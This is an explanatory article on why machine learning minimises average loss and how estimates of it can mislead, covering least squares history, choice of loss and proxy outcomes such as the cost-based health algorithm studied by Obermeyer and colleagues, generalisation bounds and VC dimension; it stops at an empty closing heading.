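# Average loss as the default objective of machine learning, and how estimates of it can mislead

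## What a learning problem consists of

In machine learning, programs take their behaviour from data instead of from rules written by a programmer. A training program works through past cases, such as old loan applications with a record of who repaid, and produces a *model*, a rule that turns an input into a prediction or an action. Most training looks for the model with the smallest average error on the past cases, in the hope that its average error on future cases will be small too. This assumes that the average is the right quantity to minimise and that past cases show what it will be on future ones, though practitioners seldom state either assumption.

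Before an algorithm can search for a model, someone has to write down what counts as a good one. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, give the form that this statement takes across the field: find a solution θ* in a feasible set Θ that maximises an objective function f. In symbols,

θ* ∈ arg max f(θ), over all θ in Θ.

Here θ is a single model. The *feasible set* Θ contains all the models the algorithm may choose from, such as every straight line or every setting of the weights in a neural network of fixed layout. The *objective* f assigns a number to each model, and "arg max" gives the model (or models, if several tie) with the largest number.

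Their simplest example is regression, the prediction of one number Y from another number X. The *loss* is the penalty for a single prediction, in this case the squared error (θ(X) − Y)², and the objective is

f(θ) = −E[(θ(X) − Y)²].

The E denotes an expected value, which is the average over all the cases the model might meet, with each case weighted by its probability. The quantity inside f is therefore the *expected loss*, which statisticians also call the *risk*. The minus sign makes f larger as the expected loss gets smaller.

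No algorithm can compute this f. That would take complete knowledge of how X and Y go together in the population, including cases that have not happened yet. The algorithm has only m recorded cases, (x₁, y₁) to (xₘ, yₘ), and from them it can form an estimate:

f̂(θ) = −(1/m) Σ (θ(xᵢ) − yᵢ)².

Without its minus sign, this is the *sample average loss*, or empirical risk. Average-loss training, also called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), chooses the model that minimises it. Since the algorithm ranks models by f̂ alone, the model that scores best on f̂ may be mediocre on f. How far it falls short on f depends on the number of cases and on how varied the feasible set is.

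Using f̂ in place of f makes sense only if the recorded cases resemble the future ones. *Learning criteria going beyond the usual risk* (Holland and Tanabe, 2021), a survey of alternatives to the average, states the usual assumption that the training cases are independent random draws from the same distribution that will produce the test cases. If the training and test distributions were unrelated, no amount of training data would help.

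Problems in other branches of machine learning have the same form. In classification, the feasible set is a set of classifiers and f measures how often a classifier picks the correct label. In unsupervised learning, where the data come without right answers, the candidates are statistical models and f measures how closely a candidate resembles a target model. *An Overview of Statistical Learning Theory* (Vapnik, 1999) shows that estimating a probability density also amounts to minimising an expected loss. In reinforcement learning, where a program acts and collects rewards, the candidates are policies, which assign probabilities to actions in each situation. Here f is the expected return, which is the average total reward, usually with later rewards discounted. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the 2019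 paper, lists average reward as another possible objective for policies.

### A worked example

Suppose a clinic wants to predict how many minutes an appointment will last from the number of complaints the patient lists when booking. It has records of five appointments. The feasible set contains just two lines. Line A predicts ten minutes per complaint, and line B always predicts three minutes more than line A.

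| Complaints (x) | Actual minutes (y) | A predicts | Loss of A | B predicts | Loss of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 13 | 9 |
| 2 | 19 | 20 | 1 | 23 | 16 |
| 3 | 31 | 30 | 1 | 33 | 4 |
| 4 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 43 | 9 |
| 5 | 56 | 50 | 36 | 53 | 9 |
| **Average** | | | **7.6** | | **9.4** |

So f̂ is −7.6 for line A and −9.4 for line B, and average-loss training picks A. Nearly all of A's loss comes from one patient, whose appointment ran six minutes past the forecast, while B is never off by more than four minutes. Neither fact affects the choice, because training compares only the two averages.

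The outcome also depends on what the feasible set contains. If the clinic allows every straight line, the best one is 11.3x − 2.7, with an average loss of 2.78 and no error above two and a half minutes. That line has a lower average loss and a smaller worst-case error than both A and B, so the apparent conflict between the two measures arose partly because the feasible set was too small.

### Where the formulation came from

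The French mathematician Adrien-Marie Legendre published the method for finding this best line in 1805, in an appendix to a work on the orbits of comets. Astronomers had more observations than unknowns, so no choice of the unknowns could remove every error. In the appendix, titled *On Least Squares* in English, Legendre conceded that "a degree of arbitrariness" enters into how the errors are distributed. He proposed making the sum of their squares as small as possible, because he knew of no principle more general, more exact or easier to apply. The method produces one linear equation for each unknown. For the clinic, with slope a and intercept b, the equations are 55a + 15b = 581 and 15a + 5b = 156, and their solution is the line above.

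Legendre pointed out that the method gives the ordinary arithmetic mean when all the measurements are of a single quantity. He also advised discarding any observation whose error looked too large to be admissible, on the grounds that it came from a faulty experiment. That is sensible for a comet, which has one true orbit. But at the clinic, it might mean discarding the 56-minute appointment, even though that appointment really took place and similar ones will occur again.

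Carl Friedrich Gauss wrote in 1809 that he had used the principle of least squares since 1795, a claim that began a dispute over priority, according to Royal Holloway's *Carl Friedrich Gauss*. Stigler (1981), in *Gauss and the Invention of Least Squares*, argues, though not conclusively, that Gauss probably had the method well before Legendre but failed to communicate it to his contemporaries. Gauss's two justifications for the method matter more to the history of the average than the dates do. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Gauss, Carl Friedrich*, the 1809 argument assumed that the arithmetic mean of repeated measurements is the value to adopt, and derived from this the bell-shaped normal distribution of errors. The argument is partly circular, since the mean is itself a least-squares estimate. In 1823 Gauss preferred to justify the method using an integral measure of loss,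 which is close to what statisticians now call expected loss.

Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University, extended the idea from measurement to decisions in general. The mathematics-history archive MacTutor dates this step to a 1939 paper that covered both estimation and hypothesis testing. *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1950), which presents the mature version, starts from a "weight function" that gives the loss from each decision under each possible true distribution. In one of his examples, an inspector must accept or reject a batch of goods after testing a few items. If the share of defective items p exceeds a tolerable level p₀, the loss from accepting the batch is c₁(p − p₀). If p is below p₀, the loss from rejecting it is c₂(p₀ − p). The constants c₁ and c₂ allow the two mistakes to be weighted differently.

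Wald defined the risk of a decision procedure as its expected loss plus the expected cost of making the observations. The standard learning problem keeps the expected loss and omits the cost of observation. To justify judging a procedure by its risk alone, Wald wrote only that it "seems reasonable" to do so. Because the distribution is unknown, his book considers both procedures that minimise an average of the risk over possible distributions and procedures that minimise the largest risk. Both approaches average the loss within each distribution.

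From the late 1960s, Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis worked on the open question of whether a model chosen on a sample would do well outside it. Vapnik's *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* (1991) describes a source of random inputs, a "supervisor" that supplies an output for each, and a learning machine with a fixed set of functions. The aim is to minimise the risk, or expected loss, but because the distribution is unknown, the empirical risk, or average loss on the sample, takes its place. Least squares and maximum likelihood, the method of choosing the model under which the data are most probable, are both instances of this principle. The ordinary law of large numbers concerns one average at a time, but Vapnik and Chervonenkis needed a version that holds for all the models in the feasible set at once. Fokoué's *Foundational Aspects of Theory of Statistical Function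 Estimation and Pattern Recognition* (2008) places this extension at the centre of their theory. Holland and Tanabe find that expected loss is central to the main theoretical textbooks since then and has a supporting role in many of the practical ones.

### Why the average became the default

An average is one of the easier properties of a population to estimate from a sample. By the law of large numbers, the sample average loss of a fixed model converges to its expected loss as the number of independent cases grows, provided that the expected loss is finite. The largest possible loss cannot be estimated this way. Holland and Tanabe give the example of estimating the mean of a normal distribution. Every estimate has infinite worst-case squared error, because the distribution can produce numbers arbitrarily far away, so worst-case error cannot be used to rank the estimates.

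Averages also take relatively little computation to minimise. A large neural network has billions of adjustable numbers, and its training set has far too many cases to go through before each adjustment. The gradient of the loss gives the direction and steepness of its change as the adjustable numbers change. Training is feasible because the sample average loss is a sum over cases, divided by m, so its gradient is the average of the gradients for single cases. Stochastic gradient descent can therefore draw a few cases at random, compute the gradient on those alone, move the adjustable numbers a small step in the opposite direction, and repeat.

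The clinic's line A shows why this works. The gradient of the squared error with respect to the slope is 2(θ(x) − y)x, which is 0, 4, −6, 0 and −60 for the five appointments. The average is −12.4, and the negative sign means that a slightly steeper line would lower the loss. The gradient from one random appointment is a poor estimate of that average, but such estimates are right on average, and over many small steps their errors tend to cancel. The largest loss is not an average of terms from individual cases, and a few random cases cannot show which case in a million has the worst prediction. The median is not such an average either, and Holland and Tanabe remark that quantiles in general are easy to compute but difficult to optimise.

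The remaining support comes from the theory of rational choice and depends on more conditions. Holland and Tanabe trace its history to an eighteenth-century puzzle from the Bernoulli family. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and receives 2ᴷ ducats, where K is the number of tosses. The expected payout is 2 × ½ + 4 × ¼ + 8 × ⅛ + …, which is infinite because every term equals 1, yet it seems irrational to pay a large amount to play. Daniel Bernoulli proposed averaging the logarithm of the payout instead. By that measure, ignoring what the player already owns, the game is worth the same as receiving four ducats for sure.

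In the twentieth century, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave this kind of reasoning an axiomatic basis. They proved that anyone whose preferences among gambles meet certain consistency conditions must rank the gambles by the expected value of some utility function. If a loss function measures utility with the sign reversed, such a person would minimise expected loss.

That "if" matters because the theorem proves only that some function exists whose average is worth maximising, not that the function is squared error in minutes. Bernoulli's coin game shows that maximising the average of the wrong quantity can lead to very bad decisions.

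### What averaging assumes

The theorem also concerns one agent choosing among its own gambles, whereas the clinic's five appointments belong to five people. An average still trades their losses against each other. Moving from line B to line A lowers the loss for four patients by 9, 15, 3 and 9, or 36 in total, and raises it for the fifth by 27. The net reduction is 9, or 1.8 per patient, which is the difference between the two averages. A unit of loss has the same weight whoever bears it, so a reduction for one patient cancels an equal increase for another, even though the fifth patient gets nothing in return for the higher loss.

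Averaging also weights each kind of case by its frequency. Suppose the clinic finds a sixth record, identical to the fifth. The average loss of line A rises to 12.3 and that of line B falls slightly to 9.3, so training now picks B. The predictions and the loss on each appointment are the same as before, but long appointments are now more common in the data. The same weighting puts rare cases at a disadvantage. If some kind of case makes up 2% of the population, a change that lowers the loss on every other case by one point improves the average as long as it raises the loss on the rare cases by less than 49. Holland and Tanabe note that when one class is very rare, even the classifier with the lowest possible error rate can do very poorly on it, and that a decision that is best on average may offer little protection against a rare catastrophe.

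They see the mean as just one property of the distribution of losses, alongside the median, the variance and many others. Convenience and precedent aside, they write, "there is in principle no reason to restrict ourselves to the mean". That goes a little too far, because a warehouse that forecasts its own stock every day bears all the losses itself. If the loss is in money and no single day can ruin it, the warehouse should care about the yearly total, which is the average multiplied by the number of days. The clinic's errors, however, fall on different people. Whether four small improvements justify one longer overrun is a judgement about those people that more data would not settle.

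## Choosing the loss, the outcome to predict and the weights

Before fitting any line, the clinic in the worked example chose to penalise errors by their square, predict minutes as the outcome, and count each appointment once. Any of these choices can change which model comes out best, and collecting more records of the same kind does not correct any of them.

### What each loss makes the best prediction

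Suppose five patients have identical records, but next year four of them have hospital bills of $0 and the fifth has a bill of $10,000. A model receives the same input for all five, so it has to make the same prediction, c, for each of them.

Under squared error, the average loss of a constant prediction c is the average of (c − y)² over the outcomes y. Its slope with respect to c is 2(c − ȳ), where ȳ is the mean outcome, so the loss is smallest at c = ȳ. Here the mean is 2, and predicting it gives an average loss of 16, compared with 20 for a prediction of 0.

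With absolute error, |c − y|, the best prediction is the median instead. Raising c slightly increases the loss for every outcome below c and reduces it by the same amount for every outcome above c, so the average falls as long as more outcomes lie above c than below. For the five patients, the median is 0, which gives an average loss of 2, compared with 3.2 for a prediction of 2.

If four out of five patients cost nothing in a year and the fifth costs 10, the mean cost is 2 and the median is 0. An insurer setting a budget needs the mean, because multiplying it by five gives the total bill. If it used the median, it would set aside nothing. The median is more useful to a patient who wants to know what a typical year costs, because it is exactly right for four of the five.

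When the outcome is a class, such as "bill" or "no bill", the simplest penalty is *0–1 loss*, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The expected loss of predicting class k is 1 − P(Y = k), so the best prediction is the most common class, here "no bill".

*Log loss* applies to models that output a probability q. The penalty is −ln q if the event happens and −ln(1 − q) if it does not. If the true probability is p, the expected loss is

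−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q).

Setting the slope of the expected log loss with respect to the predicted probability q to zero gives p/q = (1 − p)/(1 − q), where p is the true probability. This holds only when q = p. One patient in five has a bill, so p is 0.2, and the expected loss is 0.50 at q = 0.2, 0.69 at q = 0.5 and 0.93 at q = 0.01. A near-certain prediction that turns out to be wrong incurs a large loss, and that loss has no upper limit. Language models train on the same loss, applied to text.

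These results hold separately for each kind of input if the feasible set allows a separate prediction for each. A straight line does not allow this, so its predictions are a compromise between the kinds.

### Rare diseases and unequal costs

If 100 out of 10,000 patients have a disease, a model that labels everyone healthy makes 100 errors, so its average 0–1 loss is 1% and its accuracy is 99%. A second model flags 300 patients, 80 of whom are sick. It misses 20 sick patients and raises 220 false alarms, so its loss is 2.4%. The first model is better by 0–1 loss, although it finds none of the sick patients.

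The cause is that 0–1 loss gives a missed case and a false alarm the same penalty. Let a miss cost M and a false alarm cost F. For a patient with probability p of disease, flagging costs (1 − p)F on average and not flagging costs pM. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

p > F/(F + M).

If a miss and a false alarm count equally, the threshold is one half, and few patients with a rare disease reach it. If a miss counts 50 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold drops to 1/51, or about 2%. The first model's errors are then equivalent to 5,000 false alarms and the second's to 1,220. Wald's constants c₁ and c₂ weighted the factory inspector's errors in the same way.

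Training on log loss is practical even when the final output is a yes or no. If the model's probabilities are good, a hospital can move the threshold without retraining the model when the relative harm of missed cases and false alarms changes.

The Epic Sepsis Model, a warning system for a dangerous reaction to infection, often made both kinds of error. Hundreds of US hospitals deployed it before anyone had evaluated it independently, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. In a later evaluation on 38,455 hospitalisations, it caught 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. That is about seven false alarms for each correct alert, which may be acceptable if a missed case is far worse than an unnecessary check. But in that case, hospitals should also worry about the two-thirds of cases the system missed. Lowering the alert threshold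 would catch more of them but add false alarms.

Ziad Obermeyer, a physician and researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, describes a similar trade-off with implanted defibrillators, which stop fatal heart rhythms. In *Testimony Before the Committee on Oversight & Government Reform* (2025), he says that more than 300,000 Americans a year die suddenly from such rhythms, while two-thirds of implanted defibrillators never fire. The second figure is uncertain, since his *AI will transform medicine and the health care system* (2024) put it at up to one-third. With either figure, implanting more devices prevents more deaths but also gives devices to more people who never need them, and implanting fewer does the reverse. Reducing both deaths and unneeded implants requires better estimates of p.

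### Why training uses stand-in losses

Even developers who only want the fewest wrong labels do not train on 0–1 loss directly. A typical classifier computes a score s and labels the patient sick if s is positive. A tiny change in the model's adjustable numbers shifts the scores a little but usually changes no labels. The 0–1 loss then stays the same, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gradient descent has no direction to follow. Other search methods are not a general solution either, because finding the linear classifier with the fewest errors is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm can do it efficiently on every large problem.

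Developers instead minimise a smooth stand-in, called a *surrogate loss*. One example is the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−ys)), where y is +1 for sick and −1 for healthy, and s is the model's score. It equals log loss if the model converts s into a probability of sickness with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)). For a sick patient, a score of −1 has a loss of 1.31 and a score of −0.5 has a loss of 0.97. Both scores give the wrong label, but the second has a lower loss because it is closer to giving the right one.

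For a large family of bowl-shaped losses used in place of the error count, including logistic loss, the score with the lowest expected loss for an input has the same sign as the most common class for that input. Minimising such a loss also minimises the number of errors, but only if the allowed models include one that gives the best score for every input. Otherwise, the model with the lowest loss may not make the fewest errors. For example, if sick patients are coded as 1, scores of 5 and −3 for a sick patient both have a squared error of 16, though only the first gives the right label. A straight-line classifier may therefore lower its loss by moving the scores of obviously sick patients closer to 1, and mislabel borderline patients as a result.

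### When the recorded outcome is not the one that matters

This arithmetic assumes that y is the quantity of interest. Often nobody records that quantity, so developers predict a *proxy outcome*, a recorded quantity used in its place.

The best-known case concerns "high-risk care management" programmes in the United States, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are limited, so health systems buy algorithms to choose the patients. By industry estimates, these algorithms are applied to about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one of the most widely used of these algorithms. They had access to its inputs, scores and objective, which is unusual for a commercial product.

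The data came from one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015 and covered insured patients, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White. The algorithm used one year of insurance claims to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. Its inputs included diagnoses, medications and past costs but excluded race. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile of the score for enrolment, and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for a decision.

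The algorithm predicted costs well for both Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. But at the same score, Black patients were much sicker. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 active chronic conditions, against 3.8 for White patients. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that Black patients had worse hypertension, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with equal scores.

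Both findings can hold because the health system spent $1,801 less per year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers that insurance does not remove, such as transport, work and child care, and to distrust and discrimination within medicine. Their data do not show how much each contributes. Comparing average costs without adjusting for illness would have hidden the gap, because Black patients had more illnesses and therefore higher average costs ($8,442 against $7,540).

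The researchers simulated the effect on enrolment by replacing White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until patients of both races at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%. A retrained algorithm would probably achieve less, because the simulation used patients' actual health, which no algorithm can predict perfectly.

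They also trained three new predictors on two-thirds of the patients, changing only the outcome, and tested them on the remaining third. For each new score, the table shows what the patients at or above the 97th percentile accounted for.

| Outcome used in training | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of this group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
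| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total costs nearly doubled the Black share of the selected group. An insurer that only wanted to find expensive people would do worse with this change, because the group's share of total costs fell from 16.5% to 12.1%. But its share of avoidable costs, which a care programme might prevent, barely changed.

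Doctors' judgement made little difference to the share of enrolled patients who were Black. That share was 19.2%, and choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%. Choosing those with the most predicted illness within each band of scores would have raised it to 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the result, finding that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the same inputs and training process but replaced cost with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

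A count of chronic conditions is still a proxy for illness, because it depends on diagnoses, and people who see doctors less often may receive fewer of them. *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment* raises this problem for the formula that sets payments to insurers, and concludes that its own estimates of racial disparities are probably too small. The health systems also assumed that the sickest patients would benefit most from the programme. Obermeyer and colleagues did not test that assumption, and it could be false even if illness were measured better.

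### Detecting a bad proxy

Similar substitutions occur outside medicine. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) describes an admissions algorithm at St George's Medical School that was trained on past decisions and learned to screen out women and racial minorities. Britain's welfare department wanted to detect fraud but used inaccurate claims as the outcome, and inaccurate claims include honest mistakes as well as fraud.

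Leaving group membership out of the inputs does not solve this. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) varied the amount of bias in the recorded outcomes of several datasets. The resulting unfairness grew fastest where other inputs made group membership easy to infer. In two datasets where those inputs gave only weak clues to membership, even the heaviest bias produced no significant difference.

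Checking a model's accuracy on the proxy doesn't reveal the problem either, since the hospital's algorithm would have passed. Coston proposes comparing the model's expected loss on several outcomes, after recalibrating its predictions for each. The developer lists acceptable outcomes, such as grades or employment after graduation, and one that the model must not be predicting, such as race. The model passes only if its loss is lower on every acceptable outcome than on the forbidden one. In Coston's admissions example, the model passed when the forbidden outcome was gender but failed when it was race. Failing is inconclusive, because the test is designed to avoid false passes and can fail a sound model. The test also works only if somebody thinks of the right forbidden outcome beforehand.

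It is hard to tell how much practice has changed since 2019. In his 2024 written testimony to a Senate committee, Obermeyer stated that many of the biased algorithms "remain in use today" and that many developers still presented cost predictions as predictions of health needs. At the hearing, however, he said it was unclear whether the algorithm from the study was still on the market, as KFF Health News' *The Health 202* reported. In his December 2025 testimony, he urged the Food and Drug Administration to check whether medical AI predicts what its developers claim by testing it on patients who are new to the model and represent the whole population. He did not discuss cost-based tools again in that testimony.

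Other evidence suggests that the old approach persists. The trade publication HIT Consultant (2026) reports that many tools for ranking patients by risk still "explain who was expensive" and do not identify emerging illness. That is an industry opinion, and neither it nor Obermeyer's testimony gives the number of programmes involved. According to the public radio station KBIA (2025), roughly two-thirds of US hospitals use predictive algorithms, but only about 60% of those hospitals test them for accuracy and fewer than half test them for bias. Insurers face a related risk when they automate coverage decisions. Michelle Mello, who co-authored a study of the subject, warned in KFF Health News' *As AI Makes More Health Coverage Decisions, the Risks to Patients Grow* (2026) that such systems could "replicate a bad human system" because they would be trained on that system's data, though her team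 also found benefits.

### How much each record counts

The sample average loss gives every record the same weight, 1/m, so the result depends on what counts as a record. The hospital study had one record per patient per year, and Black patients made up about 12% of both the patients and the records. With one record per outpatient visit, they would have made up about 11% of the records, because they averaged 4.31 visits a year against 4.94 for White patients. With one record per emergency visit, they would have made up about 20%, because they averaged 0.35 emergency visits a year against 0.19.

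Such differences can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose the clinic has ten patients. Two come 16 times a year and the other eight come once, which makes 40 records. Model C predicts the frequent visitors' appointments better, and model D does better on everyone else's.

| | Visits per patient | Loss of C per visit | Loss of D per visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two frequent visitors | 16 | 1 | 3 |
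| Eight occasional visitors | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| **Average over 40 visits** | | **1.6** | **2.8** |
| **Average over 10 patients** | | **3.4** | **2.2** |

Ordinary average-loss training picks C, because two people supply 80% of the records. To weight by person, the clinic first averages the loss within each patient and then averages across patients:

(1/N) Σᵢ (1/nᵢ) Σⱼ ℓᵢⱼ,

where N is the number of patients, nᵢ is the number of visits by patient i, and ℓᵢⱼ is the loss on that patient's j-th visit. This picks D. If the clinic wants its daily schedule to run on time, C is the better choice, since every visit takes up a slot whoever makes it. If it wants to choose people for a care programme, each person should count once, and D is better. Developers can also give whole groups extra weight to improve their predictions, but that serves a different purpose from deciding what a record is.

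The loss function also weights some errors more than others. Under squared error in dollars, an error of $10,000 counts a hundred times as much as an error of $1,000. A few very expensive patients can therefore dominate training even when each patient has only one record.

Doctors order blood sugar tests most often for people who have diabetes or might have it, so a model trained on laboratory data with one record per test learns mostly from those people. Giving each person the same total weight stops people with many tests from counting more than people with few, but patients who have never had the test still have no records to weight. The only way to include them is to test some of them.

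## Estimating average loss from the training sample

The clinic has to estimate a line's expected loss from its average loss on the sample. How much the clinic can trust that estimate depends on whether it chose the line before looking at its recorded appointments or used those appointments to choose it.

### One model, fixed in advance

Suppose a hospital buys a finished classifier and tries it on 100 of its own patients with 0–1 loss. Nobody used these patients to build the classifier, so its loss on each of them is a random draw from the distribution whose average is the expected loss. The sample average is therefore right on average, and an inequality published by the statistician Wassily Hoeffding in 1963 limits how far off it is likely to be. Write R for the model's expected loss and R̂ for its sample average loss. If the m cases are independent and the loss always lies between 0 and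 1, then

P(|R̂ − R| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2mε²).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for ε gives the margin of error at 95% confidence:

ε = √(ln(2/0.05) / 2m).

This is about 0.136 for 100 cases and 0.0136 for 10,000, so a hundred times as many cases make the estimate ten times as precise. If the classifier gets 20 of the 100 patients wrong, its error rate on future patients is probably between 6% and 34%. The range is wide because the inequality has to hold for every distribution of losses between 0 and 1. A calculation designed for yes-or-no errors gives a narrower range, about 13% to 29%.

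The inequality does not apply directly to the clinic's squared errors, which have no upper limit. If the clinic capped them at 400, the margin would be 400 times as large. Independence also matters, because forty visits by ten patients, two of whom made 32 of the visits, contain much less information than visits by forty different patients.

### Choosing the model with the best score

Training compares many models on the same cases and keeps the best. If 1,000 classifiers each label patients by tossing a coin, every one has an expected loss of 0.5. On 100 patients, each gets an average of 50 labels right, with a standard deviation of 5. The chance that a particular classifier gets 66 or more right is about 1 in 1,100, so the best of the 1,000 will typically get about 66 right, but it should get only about 50 right on the next 100 patients.

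The score of 66 is an accurate count, but choosing the highest score also means choosing the luckiest classifier. This selection effect makes the lowest sample average loss too optimistic in general. For any fixed model θ′ in the feasible set,

min R̂(θ) ≤ R̂(θ′), and therefore

E[min R̂(θ)] ≤ E[R̂(θ′)] = R(θ′).

Since θ′ could be the model with the smallest expected loss, the minimum sample loss is, on average, at most that expected loss. The chosen model's expected loss is at least that large, so its *generalisation gap* (its expected loss minus its average loss on the training data) is zero or positive on average. For the coin-flippers, the gap is about 0.50 − 0.34 = 0.16.

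The *union bound* shows how much wider the margin of error has to be. The probability that at least one of several events happens is no more than the sum of their separate probabilities. With k models, the probability that any of the k estimates is off by ε or more is therefore at most 2k e^(−2mε²), and the margin becomes

ε = √(ln(2k/0.05) / 2m).

| Number of models | Margin with 100 cases | Margin with 10,000 cases |
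|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.136 | 0.0136 |
| 1,000 | 0.230 | 0.0230 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.296 | 0.0296 |

The best coin-flipper's error of 0.16 exceeds the margin for a single model but is well within the margin for 1,000. The number of models, k, appears inside a logarithm, so increasing it from a thousand to a million widens the margin by less than a third.

The wider margin also gives a reason to train on average loss. If every model's sample loss is within ε of its expected loss, the chosen model's expected loss is at most its sample loss plus ε. Its sample loss is no higher than that of the model with the lowest expected loss, and that model's sample loss is at most ε above its expected loss. The chosen model's expected loss is therefore at most 2ε above the lowest available, or 0.046 with 1,000 models and 10,000 cases.

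The k in the formula is the number of models the developer could have chosen, including those that didn't look promising. The same effect occurs when developers repeatedly pick the model with the best score on a single test set.

### Models that memorise

A large feasible set can contain models that fit the training cases without capturing a relationship that holds for new ones. Suppose the clinic had recorded only its first four appointments, of 10, 19, 31 and 40 minutes. The best-fitting straight line has an average loss of 0.45 on these appointments. A cubic curve can pass through all four points, so its average loss is zero. For a patient with five complaints, the line predicts 50.5 minutes and the cubic predicts 40. The fifth appointment took 56 minutes, which gives a loss of about 30 for the line and 256 for the cubic.

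A lookup table can store every training record with its correct label and return "healthy" for any other record. If the records are detailed enough that no two patients share one, the table's average loss on the sample is zero, whatever the disease. But on new patients it is no better than a model that labels everyone healthy, and collecting more records does not improve it. Statisticians call this kind of failure *overfitting* because the model fits accidents of the sample that will not recur.

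### Limiting the feasible set

The classical remedy is to keep the feasible set small enough that a low sample loss cannot easily arise by chance. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain the central idea, *uniform convergence*, in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*. It means that, with high probability, all models in the set simultaneously have a sample average loss within ε of their expected loss. The union bound proves this for a finite set, but it does not work for an infinite one, such as the set of all straight lines.

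Vapnik and Chervonenkis got around this by counting labellings instead of models. Two lines that label the training points in the same way have the same sample 0–1 loss, so they count as one. If no three of 100 points in a plane lie on one line, straight lines can divide them into two labelled classes in only 9,902 ways, out of 2¹⁰⁰ possible labellings. The proof needs an extra step because the list of labellings depends on the sample, but the margin still shrinks as m grows.

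The *VC dimension*, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the largest number of points that the models in a set can label in every possible way. For straight lines in a plane it is 3, because lines can produce all eight labellings of three points that are not all on one line, but cannot produce all sixteen labellings of any four points. For yes-or-no classifiers, uniform convergence holds for every distribution if and only if the VC dimension is finite.

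The VC dimension need not match the number of adjustable numbers, or *parameters*. Sterkenburg and colleagues give the example of the curves sin(αx), which have one parameter, α, but an infinite VC dimension, because a large enough α makes the curve wiggle as fast as needed.

A small feasible set makes the sample loss more reliable, but the best model in it may be poor, as when the clinic had only lines A and B. Vapnik and Chervonenkis also developed *structural risk minimisation*, which handles this trade-off. It arranges feasible sets from small to large and adds each set's margin of error to the sample loss as a penalty for size. In the following example, a developer has 1,000 cases and three sets, and divides the 5% chance of error equally among the sets.

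| Models in the set | Lowest sample average loss | Penalty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.200 | 0.060 | 0.260 |
| 1,000 | 0.150 | 0.076 | **0.226** |
| 1,000,000 | 0.140 | 0.096 | 0.236 |

Average-loss training would select the model with a sample loss of 0.140, but structural risk minimisation selects the one with 0.150 because the larger set of models lowers the loss by less than it raises the penalty.

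Developers rarely calculate these penalties, which are usually too pessimistic to be useful. Instead, they discourage complicated models in various ways, together called *regularisation*. A common form, weight decay, minimises R̂(θ) + λ‖θ‖², where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared parameters and the developer chooses λ. Other forms stop training early or add altered copies of the training cases, such as cropped photographs.

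### Networks that fit random labels

By the mid-2010s, neural networks with far more parameters than training cases were making good predictions. One possible explanation was that training could reach only a small part of their enormous feasible sets. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), using CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, 50,000 of them for training. They replaced the training labels with random ones, so that the labels had no relation to the photographs, and trained standard networks without changing any settings.

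| Network | Parameters | Training labels | Regularisation | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | True | Cropping and weight decay | 100% | 89.05% |
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | True | None | 100% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | Random | None | 100% | 9.78% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | True | None | 100% | 52.39% |

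Inception, a network designed for images, memorised the random labels perfectly but did no better on the test photographs than guessing among ten classes. Training took only slightly longer than with true labels. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of the random labels. The networks also fitted labels to images of pure noise.

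These results show that a bound depending only on the feasible set and the number of cases cannot explain the smaller gap with true labels. Such a bound must also hold for random labels, where the gap was about 90 percentage points, so it has to allow for a gap that large even though the gap with true labels was between 11 and 14 points. Regularisation does not explain the smaller gap either, since removing it lowered test accuracy by only about three points. The fully connected network had slightly more parameters than Inception and the same training accuracy but did far worse on the test, so a developer could not have used parameter count or training accuracy to pick the better network.

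*The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) describes such results as a "breakdown of traditional theory". The theory does stop being useful for these networks, but its theorems still hold. They guarantee a small gap when the feasible set is limited, and do not determine the size of the gap otherwise.

### Double descent and benign overfitting

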